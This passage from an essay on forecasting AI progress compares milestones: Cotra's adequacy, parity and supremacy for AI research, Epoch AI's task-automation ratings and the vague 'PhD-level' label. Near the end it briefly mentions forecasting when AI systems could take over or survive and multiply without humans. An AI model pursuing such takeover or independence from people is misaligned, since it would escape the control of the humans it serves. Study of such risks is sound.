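A hypothetical AI laboratory makes 100 units of progress a year. It would make 40 without AI and 10 without people. It has passed adequacy, because its AI can make some progress alone. It has not reached parity, because it would lose 90 units without people and only 60 without AI. The two losses add up to more than 100 because people and AI make each other more productive. If the AI improved enough to make 45 units alone while people alone still made 40, the laboratory would have reached parity.

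Cotra applies the three milestones to AI research and to AI production, which includes the factories and power plants behind the chips. In 2026, she thought AI research was very close to adequacy and might reach parity a couple of years later and supremacy within a year after that. The AI Futures Project's "Automated Coder" milestone resembles parity, but only for coding. It is reached when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

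What would follow from these milestones is much clearer than what would follow from "PhD-level" ability. Cotra argues that at parity in AI research, the field would have the work of millions of AI researchers instead of thousands of human ones, and progress would speed up enormously. This prediction is specific enough for critics to dispute, for instance because experiments would still need computing power.

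The milestone's weakness is that nobody can directly observe when it is reached. No company will dismiss its researchers to find out how much it needs them, and Cotra accepts that an AI could reach adequacy unnoticed because nobody would hand research to a system that could barely do it. Outsiders would have to rely on estimates, and the companies would hold most of the evidence.

Another option is to measure the share of research work that AI does, as Anthropic's automation index tries to do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* proposes a public version, modeled in name on O\*NET, an American database of occupations. It divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 on how far current AI automates it. Forecasters could then track the ratings each year instead of waiting for one dramatic event.

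A high average could still be misleading. If AI fully automated 59 of 60 tasks, the automated share would be 98%. But if the last task were deciding which experiments to run, the whole laboratory might still have to wait for a few people. The ratings are also judgements, and raters may disagree.

| Milestone | Does it have one meaning? | Can people date it? | Does it resist selective reporting? | Is it a guide to what comes next? |
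|---|---|---|---|---|
| "PhD-level" | No | Only on a named exam | Partly | Weak |
| First new discovery | No | Often disputed | No | Depends on how many problems were tried |
| 50% time horizon | Yes | Yes, up to about 16 hours | Mostly | Fair for software, uncertain for research |
| Parity in AI research | Yes | Only by estimate | No, since companies hold the evidence | Strong, if Cotra's argument is right |
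| Share of tasks automated | For a fixed list of tasks | As a gradual trend | Depends on who gives the ratings | Depends on which tasks remain |

### The case for keeping a coarse label

The label "PhD-level" is vague, but it still has advantages. Most people have a rough idea of what someone with a PhD can do, while few know what a 16-hour time horizon means. Cotra herself warns that dry phrases such as "cognitive tasks" lose people's attention. The label has also stayed in use while more precise measures became outdated. GPQA was saturated within three years, and METR's tasks became too short.

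A precise definition can also exclude important results. If a system proved an important theorem but wrote it up badly, Cotra's prediction about a mathematics paper would strictly remain unmet, though most people would think something important had happened. A coarse label allows for that judgement.

These reasons justify using the label in conversation, but they do not make it useful for forecasting. The label lasts partly because people can change its meaning whenever an old test becomes too easy. It also encourages people to assume that an AI that is good at research has the other abilities a researcher has. Almost anyone with a doctorate in mathematics could organise a child's birthday party. In August 2026 Cotra could not find a documented case of an AI doing so from start to finish, although AI had produced publishable mathematics.

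"Artificial general intelligence" is also a vague term, so Cotra starts with the consequence that makes a forecast worth making. In Planned Obsolescence, she says her professional interest is in whether AI could take over the world, so she forecasts when AI systems could survive and multiply if every human died. Someone who wants to know when AI will speed up medicine needs a different milestone, such as the share of new drug candidates that work in trials.

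For new research results, a success rate would be a more useful milestone than a first success. Outsiders could choose 100 open questions of thesis size from several fields, give each AI system one attempt at each question, and publish every answer, including the failures. A system would reach the milestone when it answered half of the questions correctly without human help. No company could bring the date forward by trying more problems or hiding its failures. *FrontierMath Erdős* is already a similar test for mathematics, though its problems are harder. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% on it.
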